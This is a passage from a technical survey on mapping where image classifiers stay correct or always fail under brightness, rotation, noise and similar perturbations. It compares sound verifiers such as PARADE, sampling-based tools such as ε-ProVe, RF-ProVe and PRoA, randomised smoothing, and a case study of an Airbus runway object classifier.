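Chehade and colleagues also describe a faster version that first solves a continuous approximation and then uses on/off variables only for units whose state is unclear. It is up to six times as fast, but it is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only if the other units stay in the states the approximation gave them. Otherwise the ball could be too large, so a certificate from this version also depends on that condition.

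### What verifiers handled in 2026

A mapping program can use an existing verifier to compute the bounds and check, for each box, whether any setting changes the label and whether any setting keeps it. The 2026 competition's input format can express both checks because it allows conditions joined by "and" and "or".

Ladner and colleagues list 3,618 competition problems on 553 networks. Some have millions of weights but only a few inputs, like a classifier with perturbation layers in front.

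| Benchmark | Free inputs | Weights and other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| Aircraft taxiing, with a network that generates the camera image | 4 | 203,000 |
| Generated images of a car at a given distance | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 905,000 to 1.7 million |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, residual networks | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
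| CIFAR-10 photographs, small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG16 | about 150,000 | 138 million |

The taxiing and car benchmarks most resemble a perturbation map. In the car benchmark, one input sets the distance to the car and four others vary the scene. A first network turns these five numbers into an image, and a second estimates the distance from that image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network.

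The table lists the problems the organisers set, not the ones the tools solved. The VGG16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, so their difficulty varies. In 2023, Munakata and colleagues thought their boundary search could not handle VGG16, and its inclusion here doesn't show that anyone can map a whole parameter space for it. A map needs many proofs per image, and the competition allows up to 100 seconds for a single proof on the CIFAR-100 networks.

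The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It also handles sines, cosines and max-pooling; the 2022 version of the boundary search could not handle max-pooling. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without cuts, came ninth out of thirteen.

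A map's bounds are guaranteed only if the verifier that produced them is sound, and not every competition tool offers proofs. SobolBox, for instance, searches for a network's extreme outputs and can report that a property holds when the extremes it has found do not violate it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

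## Certifying that an input is always misclassified

A counterexample proves that the label can change but does not show how much of the parameter space is affected. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, calls a counterexample a witness to the failure of robustness. A network's scores change continuously, so parameter settings very close to the counterexample also change the label, unless the top two scores tie at the counterexample.

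A limit on how fast the scores change extends the certificate from a single point to a region around it. In the darkening example, label 2 leads by 0.3 at θ = 0.4, and this lead changes by at most 1 per unit of θ. Label 2 therefore wins everywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. This certificate shows where the failure occurs and how far it extends, at minimum, in each direction. For a deep network, provable limits of this kind are usually so loose that the certified interval would be tiny, and researchers use a verifier's bounds instead.

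### Three claims about failure

Three different claims about a region η can all sound like "the classifier fails here":

- **Some setting fails.** There is a θ in η with f(g(θ, x)) ≠ f(x).
- **Every setting fails.** For all θ in η, f(g(θ, x)) ≠ f(x). This is MR.
- **Every setting gives the same wrong label.** There is one label t ≠ f(x) such that f(g(θ, x)) = t for all θ in η.

If the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout a region, the region is MR, and if a region is MR, some setting in it fails. Neither implication holds in reverse. In the darkening example with three labels, the interval from 0 to 0.4 contains failures but is not MR. The interval from 0.4 to 0.8 is MR, but the label is 2 up to θ = 0.65 and 3 after that.

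Proving that a region has a single wrong label t needs no special MR test, because the verifier can run an ordinary robustness check with t in place of the reference label. But an MR region with several wrong labels then needs several certificates, in this case one on each side of 0.65.

### How PARADE builds a region of errors

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the main tool for constructing such regions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Their program, PARADE, expands known adversarial examples into a box in which every point gets the same wrong label. For rotations and other geometric changes, the box lies in the parameter space, so it is an MR region in exactly the sense used here. PARADE works as follows:

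1. Attack the network to collect points that get a chosen wrong label, and fit a box around them.
2. Compute a linear lower bound on that label's lead over its closest rival in the box. If the bound is never negative, return the box.
3. Otherwise, shrink the box to bring the bound's minimum closer to zero, and go back to step 2.

The first box can contain correctly classified points, because the true region of errors is rarely a box. PARADE removes these points by shrinking the box in steps. At each step, it shrinks the box until the minimum of the current bound rises to a fraction c of its negative value, then recomputes the bound for the smaller box. Shrinking in one step until the bound is nowhere negative would often make the box needlessly small, because the bound was computed for a larger box, where it is looser. In one experiment with 46 starting boxes, raising c from 0.45 to 0.85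 increased the number of certified regions from 25 to 44 and the average time from 264 to 871 seconds.

PARADE also moves each side of the box separately. In the parameter space, it looks for the new box with the largest volume. For pixel changes, it uses an LP to maximise the sum of the side lengths. The resulting box can fix a few pixels at a single value while leaving most pixels a wide range.

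In the example with darkening θ and patch density φ, the MR area is a triangle with corners at (0.1, 0), (0.7, 0) and (0.4, 0.3). Suppose the attack finds points only in the left half, so the first box covers θ from 0.1 to 0.4 and φ from 0 to 0.3. Label 2's lead there is exactly θ − 0.1 − φ, with a minimum of −0.3. With c = 0.65, the next box's minimum may be as low as −0.195, and the largest such box covers θ from 0.1525 to 0.4 and φ from 0 to 0.2475. Further rounds end at the box with θ from 0.25 to 0.4 and φ from 0 to 0.15, where label 2 leads everywhere except for a tie at one corner. This box covers a quarter of the triangle, so a complete map would need more boxes.

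The attack only influences where PARADE searches, and the verifier supplies the proof, so any box that PARADE returns is sound if the verifier is. Dimitrov and colleagues also prove that the shrinking converges quickly if the bounds always tighten on smaller boxes. Most practical verifiers occasionally violate this condition, and PARADE may then return nothing.

### What PARADE certified

In the pixel experiments, each pixel value could change independently by up to a limit between 0.006 and 0.12. Dimitrov and colleagues took the first 100 test images of each dataset and kept the correctly classified ones. For each of these images, they ran PARADE on every wrong label that the attack could produce. The baseline moved all sides of the box by the same amount.

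| Network | Units | Pairs | Certified by PARADE | Median images per region | Average time (s) | Certified by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 53 | 53 | 10^121 | 114 | 41 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 | 32 | 10^494 | 74 | 31 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 29 | 28 | 10^137 | 880 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 | 44 | 10^486 | 113 | 28 |
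| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 | 36 | 10^573 | 404 | 26 |

The paper's introduction gives a time of about two minutes for the regions of 10^573 images, but the average for that network was 404 seconds, nearly seven minutes.

The geometric experiments combined three or four parameters, such as rotation, scaling and shearing, on networks trained to be less sensitive to such changes. Across nine combinations of network and transformation, PARADE certified regions for 356 of 392 pairs. A baseline that divided the first box into more pieces without shrinking them certified regions for 33. The largest regions, with a median of at least 10^599 images, came from the small CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 2.5°, scaling of up to 10% and slight shearing. PARADE certified regions for all 29 pairs in that test and took about 23 minutes on average.

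These success rates apply only to pairs for which an attack had already found errors, and Dimitrov and colleagues chose the limits so that attacks would sometimes succeed. The rates therefore measure how reliably PARADE turns known errors into a region, not how often the classifiers fail. Dimitrov and colleagues name scale as the main obstacle to practical use, because the verifiers PARADE depended on could not handle ImageNet networks.

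### Why 10^573 images can be a tiny share

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the count of images in a region is the product of how many values each number can take. A region of 10^573 images therefore allows each number only about 1.5 values on average. In that experiment, each number could change by up to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which covers up to five of the 256 levels that image files normally use. This gives up to 5^3072, or about 10^2147, possible images. The region would contain about one in 10^1574 of them, so random pixel noise would almost never produce an image in the region.

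The geometric counts are even harder to interpret. The certified region has only three or four dimensions, but the verifier encloses the resulting images in a set with thousands. The figure of 10^599 is a lower bound on the number of images in that set, which includes images that no rotation, scaling or shearing could produce. For the same regions, the upper bound is 10^1173.

The useful figure for mapping the parameter space is the share of Θ that the region fills, which Dimitrov and colleagues do not report in their results tables. That share equals the probability that a setting falls in the region only if all settings are equally likely, which is rarely true of the lighting conditions in which a camera is used.

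### Failing almost everywhere

Dimitrov and colleagues compared their certified regions with boxes of rotation, scaling and shearing settings in which the classifier mislabeled at least 90% of samples. They adapted an earlier method to find these boxes. It found 24, with an average failure rate of 95.5%.

They then sampled the corner of each box closest to the unaltered image, a smaller box with sides a tenth as long. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half the samples failed, and in nine of them none did. With three parameters, such a corner fills only 0.1% of the box, so it barely affects the average. But it contains the mildest changes, which an engineer is most likely to care about. An MR certificate rules out even small exceptions like these.

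### Later work on certified wrong labels

Little work since PARADE has certified that a classifier is wrong throughout a region of perturbations, and PARADE seems to have no direct successor. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020), an earlier paper, described a way to list whole regions of misclassified digits in small networks, with one set of inequalities for each activation pattern.

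The closest later method comes from research on explaining automated decisions. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) look for changes that would reverse a decision, such as the income at which a bank's model would approve a rejected loan. A single income is of little use if a slightly different one leads to another rejection, so they look for a box of changes that all lead to approval. If the classifier has only two labels, such a box is an MR region, although in this case the applicant wants the label to change.

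PARADE starts from known errors and maximises the size of the box, whereas Maragno and colleagues fix the size and minimise the distance from the original input. Their program proposes the closest box, searches it for a point with the original label, and adds that point as a constraint before proposing the next box. It stops when it finds no such point, up to a small numerical tolerance. Applied to perturbations, the same search would find the mildest set of conditions under which a classifier always fails.

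The tests used tabular datasets with 4 to 34 features and networks with at most 100 units. For perturbation regions with sides of 0.1, on features scaled from 0 to 1, verifying a network with 50 units took an average of 1.4 seconds with 4 features and 19 seconds with 34. With 100 units and 34 features, half of the 20 runs reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

### Repairing a network over a region

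Munakata and colleagues intend for engineers to know a classifier's weak ranges in advance, and an engineer who knows them can try to repair the network there. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) repair a network for all the points of a line or polygon at once.

Changing a weight in a ReLU network normally changes both the scores on each linear piece and the boundaries of the pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the second copy computes the scores. If they change only the second copy, the pieces stay where they are and the scores depend linearly on the weights of any one layer. An LP then finds the smallest change to that layer that gives the desired label at the corners of every piece, and therefore everywhere on the line or polygon.

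In one experiment, they repaired a network against a perturbation with one parameter, the density of fog. They required the label to stay correct at every point on the line between a clear MNIST digit and a foggy version of it. Repairing the last layer for 100 such lines took 18 seconds. Accuracy on foggy test digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clear ones fell by 5.9 percentage points.

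With the better of two settings, ordinary retraining on points sampled from the same lines reached 79.5% accuracy on foggy digits and lost only 3.2 points on clear ones. With the other setting, it lost 31.4 points on clear digits. Neither setting guaranteed the label between the sampled points, so provable repair offered that guarantee here rather than higher accuracy.

Repairing only the MR intervals could allow the LP to change labels on the rest of the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided this by including the whole line in the repair. The target must also be the true label, which may differ from the reference label.

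The size of the region also affects whether repair succeeds and how long it takes. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a barrier certificate only in the area around a new obstacle. On two control tasks, repair failed when this area was 0.6 times its default size. Repair took 8 to 15 seconds at 0.8 and 1.0 times the default size, and 95 and 160 seconds at 1.2 times.

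### Retraining on regions of violations

In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) used exact regions of unsafe inputs to retrain networks. In each round, they computed all of these regions, added examples from them to the training data and retrained the network. They repeated this until a verifier proved the network safe. They repaired every network they tested for aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing, with little loss of performance.

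Clement and colleagues showed that the regions can be approximate. Their enumeration-guided training labels each sampled state as a violation or not, then fits many decision trees to these labeled states. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the program draws training examples from boxes that the trees consistently mark as violations. On a robot arm, this training raised the certified share of safe states from 49% to 70%.

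These boxes should cover all the violations, but may also include other states. Including those states only wastes some samples, because the program checks every example before training on it. Missing a region is more serious, because the network gets no examples from it. The formal verifier at the end will still find the violation, but the failed proof takes a lot of computation and the network then needs more training. A list of MR regions has the opposite requirement, since one setting that keeps the label makes a certificate false, while a missing region only lowers the coverage.

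The method also cut the average time to a verified certificate from 219 to 108 seconds on the pendulum and from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds on the robot arm. On a task with a small race car, the baseline reached its limit of 150 minutes without a certificate, while the new method finished in 29 minutes. The averages come from only three runs, and the baseline's times on the robot arm varied widely, so the exact speedup there is uncertain.

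### Fallback rules

A fallback rule hands a decision to a person or a simpler system when the classifier is likely to be wrong. An engineer could base one on an MR region, such as by ignoring the label when a light sensor shows that the scene is too dark. But an MR certificate covers only one image, so the engineer would need maps of many typical images. Rejecting the label only at MR settings would be too lenient, because it can also change at unknown settings. A cautious rule accepts the label only in regions that are CR for all the mapped images, and the MR regions show where the fallback is certain to be needed.

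Clement and colleagues tested a similarly cautious rule for controlling a car. Before each action, their program predicts the car's next state. If that state lies outside the certified safe set, a backup controller takes over, and the car can also brake. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the main controller alone crashed every time and the backup controller alone crashed four times. With the rule, the car never crashed, and the rule overrode the main controller 58% of the time on average.

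## Regions certified by sampling

Sampling needs only the network's labels, whereas exact enumeration and guaranteed bounds need its weights. A program picks random perturbation settings in a box, runs the classifier on the altered images and checks whether the labels agree. This works for any network and any perturbation, including rotations. It also makes MR as easy to test as CR, because the program only checks whether each label differs from the reference label, regardless of which other label the classifier gives. However, the certificate covers nearly all of a box rather than all of it.

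### How many points a box needs

Suppose less than a fraction R of a box keeps the reference label. A random point from the box then keeps it with probability below R, and n independent points all keep it with probability below Rⁿ. If the program draws enough points to bring Rⁿ down to a small number δ, and all of them keep the label, it can state with confidence 1 − δ that at least a fraction R of the box does too. This takes

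n ≥ ln δ / ln R

points. With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, the formula gives 6.908/0.005013 = 1,378.1, so the program needs 1,379 points. Neither the number of parameters nor the size of the network appears in it. Marzari and colleagues take the formula from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits.

The 99.9% confidence means that the test passes a box of less than 99.5% purity with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so a program that tests thousands of boxes could pass several bad ones. To be 99.9% confident in 10,000 boxes at once, the program has to lower δ for each box to about 0.001/10,000, which raises n to 3,216. Marzari and colleagues give 3,250 and use 3,500 in their experiments. Because n depends on the logarithm of δ, 10,000 times as many boxes need only 2.3 times as many points per box. Raising the required purity R from 99.5% to 99.95%, by contrast, takes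 ten times as many.

A box can pass the test and still contain failures. If the constant in the darkening example's f₁ is 0.3995 instead of 0.1, the label changes only between θ = 0.3995 and θ = 0.4005, which is 0.1% of the range. The probability that all 1,379 random points miss this interval is 0.999^1379, or about 25%. The program would then certify the whole range from 0 to 1, and the certificate would be correct, since 99.9% of the range keeps the label. The breadth-first search would find the failure every time, because its LP minimizes the lead between 0 and 0.4, and the minimum is at 0.4.

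### ε-ProVe: sample, file, split

Marzari and colleagues built this test into ε-ProVe, the program they proposed along with the AllDNN-Verification problem. It starts with the whole input domain and repeats three steps:

1. Draw n random points in a box and run the network on each.
2. If all the points are safe, file the box as safe. If all of them are unsafe, file it as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and test both parts with new points, unless it has reached the minimum size. Boxes of that size stay unknown.

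If "safe" means that the label stays the same, the two lists contain approximate CR and MR regions. The procedure resembles branch and bound, which can leave a pure box undecided because its guaranteed bounds enclose the true range of scores. Sampling can instead lead the program to mistake a mixed box for a pure one, because the sampled range lies inside the true one.

ε-ProVe comes with two guarantees. The first concerns purity: with the chosen confidence, failures fill at most a fraction 1 − R of each box on the safe list. The theorem sets n according to the number of boxes returned. Strictly, it should count every box tested, including those the program later cuts, since each test is another chance for a bad box to pass. But 3,500 points are enough for about 41,600 tests, so the difference probably matters little in practice.

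The second guarantee concerns coverage. Scale each of the d parameters to run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the side of the smallest box. If the safe set divides into boxes whose sides are all at least kε, for some k of 3 or more, then the returned boxes cover at least

((k − 2)/k)^d

of it. The program can lose up to one grid cell at each end of a side, because the true edges need not line up with its cuts. The guarantee also requires R > 1 − ε^d. A box filed as unsafe may contain a few safe settings that the sample missed, and this condition ensures that they cannot fill a whole grid cell.

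In the original two-pixel example, the shorter CR interval is 0.1 long. With ε = 1/128, k is 12, so the guaranteed coverage is 10/12, or 83%. The grid cells entirely inside the two CR intervals cover about 98%. The condition on R also holds, since 0.995 is more than 1 − 1/128.

With two or more parameters, the conditions are much harder to meet. No finite list of boxes exactly fills a region with a slanted edge, so the theorem doesn't apply to the triangle in the example with darkening and a patch. The experiments don't meet the condition on R either. With R = 0.995 and two inputs, ε has to be above 0.07, but one box the program returned measured about 0.0002 by 0.0004. The evidence for coverage in these runs therefore comes from the comparison with other methods.

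| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share found safe | Time | Reference share | Reference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network 20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Small network 56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact) | 196 min |
| Small network 68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 0.3 s | 31.72% (exact) | 210 min |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
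| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 s | 55.93% (sampled) | 0.4 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) | 0.6 s |

Marzari and colleagues computed the sampled references by drawing a million points from the whole domain. This method estimates the size of the safe set in under a second but does not list the regions. Across all their benchmarks, ε-ProVe fell short of the reference by an average of 1.27%.

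The exact method's times look longer than necessary. The small networks have 64 units, which gives about 2,080 linear pieces by the single-layer estimate. Hyperlyve would probably list them in seconds.

Marzari and colleagues also checked the purity guarantee by running an exact counter on each of the 252 safe boxes of small network 68. The guarantee held, although "safe" did not always mean "no failures". Two boxes contained failures, which filled 0.031% of one and 0.049% of the other, both less than a tenth of the permitted 0.5%.

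The number of boxes depends heavily on where the program cuts. On the collision-avoidance network in the table, five cutting rules gave between 1,613 and 31,515 boxes. Rules that picked an input at random did worst. The rule in the table is to look for the cut that best separates safe sample points from unsafe ones.

### RF-ProVe: random trees propose the boxes

Long lists of boxes are hard for an engineer to read, and they can exhaust a computer's memory. In November 2025, Marzari and colleagues posted a successor, RF-ProVe, that aims for fewer and larger boxes. It first labels 20,000 random points from the whole domain and trains many decision trees on random selections of them. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, with at most five cuts leading to any one box. The program keeps the boxes whose sampled points all have the desired output, then draws n new points in each and discards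 the box if even one fails. It adds trees until the remaining boxes reach a target coverage, which it estimates with further samples.

The filter matters because a tree is fitted to make its boxes look pure. Filtering cut the share of the listed regions filled by failures from 3.54% to 0.3% on a spacecraft-landing task, and from 3.43% to 0.3% on a task where an aircraft rejoins a formation. It made little difference on the pole-balancing task, where the share fell from 0.39% to 0.3%.

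RF-ProVe skips the filter when a box already holds at least n training points. The formula for n assumes that the program fixes the box before drawing the points, but the tree used those points to place the box's sides. The resulting error is probably small with so many points, but the formula doesn't account for it. Drawing fresh points for every box would avoid the problem, but would require 1,379 runs of the network per box.

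Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, whose regions are sound. The coverage targets were 90% for the first and last tasks and 75% for the other two.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Failures in regions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
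| Balancing a pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Landing a spacecraft | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

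RF-ProVe needed the fewest regions on three tasks and tied with PREMAP on the fourth. Only RF-ProVe reached the target on the formation task, where ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. But RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe on the pole-balancing task and almost five times slower on the spacecraft-landing task, although Marzari and colleagues write that it needs less computation time on all tasks.

The RF-ProVe paper does not test image classifiers, on the grounds that regions of pixel values have no clear meaning for a safety analysis. That reason does not apply to a perturbation map, where a box is a range of brightness and patch density. RF-ProVe should work on this kind of map without changes, since it only needs to run the combined network.

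### One failure rate for the whole range

Sampling can also give a single figure for all of Θ. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) certifies an image if a random setting changes its label with a probability of less than 5%. It keeps sampling until its estimate is clearly on one side of that limit. Stopping as soon as the data look good would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval, so PRoA uses a wider one that holds at every possible stopping time. At 99.99% confidence, it needs about 3,800 points even if none of them fails, while a test with a fixed sample size, like the one for boxes, would need 180. Unlike the test for boxes, PRoA can also certify an image when a few points fail.

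They compared these certificates with a grid search for failures on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results for a normally trained network.

| Perturbation | Certified | No failure on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 35° | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| Translation by up to 30% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 67.1% | 45.4% |
| Hue shift by up to 90° | 79.6% | 76.9% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% each | 84.1% | 72.6% |

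At least 115 of the 1,000 images under brightness and contrast changes, and at least 217 under scaling, had a certificate even though the grid search found a setting that changed their label. These certificates are still correct, because each one allows failures on up to 5% of the range. However, they don't locate the failures, whereas ε-ProVe's boxes locate them at least roughly.

PRoA's strength is that it works on networks far too large for exact enumeration. It handled four ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer that took 34 to 71 seconds per image, depending on the perturbation.

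### Whether probabilistic answers are enough

Marzari and colleagues argue that probabilistic answers are necessary because exact enumeration is #P-hard. Their argument is good for very large networks and for maps with many parameters, but weak for a map of brightness against patch density, because exact tools can already list hundreds of thousands of regions in two dimensions.

The main objection is that a box of 99.5% purity can still contain a failure that an attacker will find or a rare condition will trigger. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) notes that safety-critical applications typically require a worst-case analysis, and that adversarial examples often fill a negligible share of the input space. Random points are then unlikely to hit them.

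Supporters of probabilistic guarantees reply that the worst case is often the wrong thing to measure. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that most real inputs don't come from an adversary, and requires only that a network's label stay the same with a set probability. According to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), the distance to the nearest failure is a poor guide to how common failures are. For training, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all, which reduces the loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

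Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, repeat the complaint that a single bad input makes a formal verifier reject a whole region. A sound map avoids this problem. Marzari et al. also concede that the tolerance limit is a relatively weak guarantee, because it bounds how many future samples break a limit but not by how much. The remaining 0.5% of a certified box may therefore include settings where the classifier is confidently wrong.

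Sampling suits an engineer who wants to compare two classifiers, estimate a failure rate or decide where to collect more training images. For these tasks, a few missed failures do little harm, and a fast, nearly complete map is more useful than a sound one that covers half of Θ. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution of settings matches actual use, a limitation that *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) also stresses. In the example where the label changes only between 0.3995 and 0.4005, darkening the image by a random amount causes a failure once in 1,000 pictures. If a camera had a fixed filter that darkened every picture by 0.4, the classifier would get this image wrong every time.

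The objection is right when an attacker can choose the setting, because one failure is enough. It is also right when a safety argument requires zero failures, or when the system will process so many pictures that rare failures add up. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 10,000 independent pictures produce 50 errors on average. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below one in a million requires 6.9 million sampled points without a failure. PRoA ran ResNet-50 on about 370 rotated images per second, so this would take about five hours for one image.

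Li and colleagues' method also uses random points, to propose regions that a verifier then tries to prove. Their experiments and those for ε-ProVe test the same safety property on seven of the same collision-avoidance networks. On these networks, Li and colleagues' program took 11 to 37 times as long as ε-ProVe and left 3.8% to 7.6% of the probability undecided. The comparison is rough because they used faster hardware and assumed normally distributed inputs. On a rocket-landing network with nine inputs, their program left 8% to 65% undecided, so proof becomes much harder as inputs are added.

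### Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but it replaces the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to its input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy version and returns the most common label. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p above one half, the smoothed label cannot change within a distance of

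r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every input with another label lies beyond a single flat border. If the border is at distance r, the noise stays on the near side with probability Φ(r/σ), and the smoothed label changes exactly at the border.

*TSS* (2020) explains that semantic perturbations, such as rotations and brightness changes, have only a few parameters but alter the pixels far more than certificates based on pixel noise allow. *TSS* therefore adds the noise to the parameters. In the original two-pixel example, the noise darkens or brightens the image by a random amount. With σ = 0.5, the total darkening at θ = 0 is below 0.1 with probability 57.9% and above 0.7 with probability 8.1%. The label is 1 in both ranges, so its probability is 66%, and the certificate covers changes in θ of up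 to about 0.21.

The original classifier changes its label at 0.1, less than half that distance. The smoothed classifier returns label 1 at every θ from 0 to 1, so the MR interval has disappeared. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an engineer who deploys the original cannot use it. *Position* (2025) draws the same distinction, describing the smoothed classifier as a reconstruction of the model and the certificate as applying to that reconstruction.

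Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the idea to rotations and translations. Interpolation and rounding complicate this, because rotating a picture by 10° and then by 5° does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15°. The noisy versions of a rotated image are therefore not quite rotations of the original, and a valid certificate has to allow for this error. They bounded it either statistically or by computing which original images could have produced the rotated one.

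The amount of noise limits the size of the certified range. With a smoothing parameter of 18°, *DeformRS* (2021) certified the correct label for 98.06% of MNIST digits at rotations of up to 10°, but for none at 30°. With the parameter doubled, it certified 96.49% at 30° and none at 45°.

Smoothing may add little robustness. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) tested gamma correction, a nonlinear change in brightness, on CIFAR-10. The smoothed classifier was about as robust in practice as an unsmoothed network trained on altered images. The benefit of smoothing was the certificate, which the program computed from 100,000 noisy versions of each image.

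In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026), Niazi, Anani and colleagues learn the directions of change from data. They find the 500 training images most similar to the input and measure how those images differ from one another. They add more noise in the directions where the images vary most, and the certified region is an ellipsoid stretched along the same directions. In a test on 100 photographs of faces at σ = 0.5, they certified the correct answer to whether the person was smiling for 92% of the photographs. Ordinary smoothing certified 45%, because strong pixel noise made the network answer "no smile" every time. The same σ does not mean the same size of change in the two methods, so the gap partly reflects how each one scales its noise.

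The certificate uses only 100 noisy versions of each image. If all 100 get the same label, the formula for boxes gives a lower limit on p of 0.001^(1/100), or 93.3%, so r cannot exceed 1.5σ. The guarantee also assumes that the noise distribution stays fixed when the image changes. A deployed system that receives only the altered image would find different neighbours and build a slightly different smoothed classifier, which the certificate does not cover.

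The ellipsoid surrounds the original image and has no axis for brightness or rotation, so an engineer cannot tell from it which shooting conditions are safe. Certificates over named parameters, like those of Fischer and colleagues, give a range of angles, but only one range around the origin. To map Θ, an engineer would have to repeat the calculation from many other settings, and the map would describe the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

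## Case studies: maps of classifiers built for use

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) had to assess an existing classifier, so they could not replace it with a smoothed one. Airbus was developing the network to help pilots on the ground. It classifies 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLU units and labels 85.3% of the test images correctly. It is a prototype that Airbus does not plan to use in products in this form.

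### The Airbus classifier and its three perturbations

Elboher and colleagues studied brightness, contrast and noise. A brightness change adds one number, between −β and β, to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε, so it has 1,024 parameters, while brightness and contrast have one each.

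An extra layer in front of the network applies these changes. It can combine brightness with noise, but not contrast with noise, because that would multiply two unknowns.

For each image, they used the verifier Marabou to check whether any change within the given limits alters the label. They tested only correctly classified images, so the reference label is also the true label here.

### How monotonicity saves queries

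A proof for brightness changes of up to 0.3 also covers changes of up to 0.2, because the smaller range lies inside the larger one. For the same reason, a counterexample within 0.2 shows that the range up to 0.3 fails. This property, monotonicity, lets a program deduce many answers without running the verifier.

Elboher and colleagues combined five noise limits with six brightness limits, giving a grid of 30 questions per image. Their program starts at the highest noise limit and the lowest brightness limit. If Marabou finds a counterexample, all higher brightness limits fail at that noise limit too, and the program moves to the next lower noise limit. If Marabou finds a proof, all lower noise limits hold at that brightness limit too, and the program moves to the next higher brightness limit.

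This path follows the border between the ranges that hold and those that fail, so it needs at most ten queries if Marabou answers all of them. The program actually made about 12 per image because it can't deduce anything from a timeout. It still deduced 59% of the answers, compared with 62% for a binary search over nine limits.

Monotonicity applies to ranges, not to single settings. In the original two-pixel example, the label changes at θ = 0.4, so the range from 0 to 0.8 fails even though the label at 0.8 itself is unchanged.

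A search that tests single images can therefore miss a failure. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much haze, blur or contrast change a traffic-sign classifier tolerates. Its faster method is a binary search that tests one altered image at a time, moving to stronger haze if the label holds and to weaker haze if it changes. In the version of the darkening example where the label changes only between 0.39 and 0.41, this search would test 0.5 first, find the label unchanged, continue towards 1 and miss the failure.

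Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and offer a slower version that uses Marabou to check whole ranges of haze. Both versions gave the same haze limits on 30 images and two small networks. The researchers don't claim that the limits would match on other images.

### Why noise did the most damage

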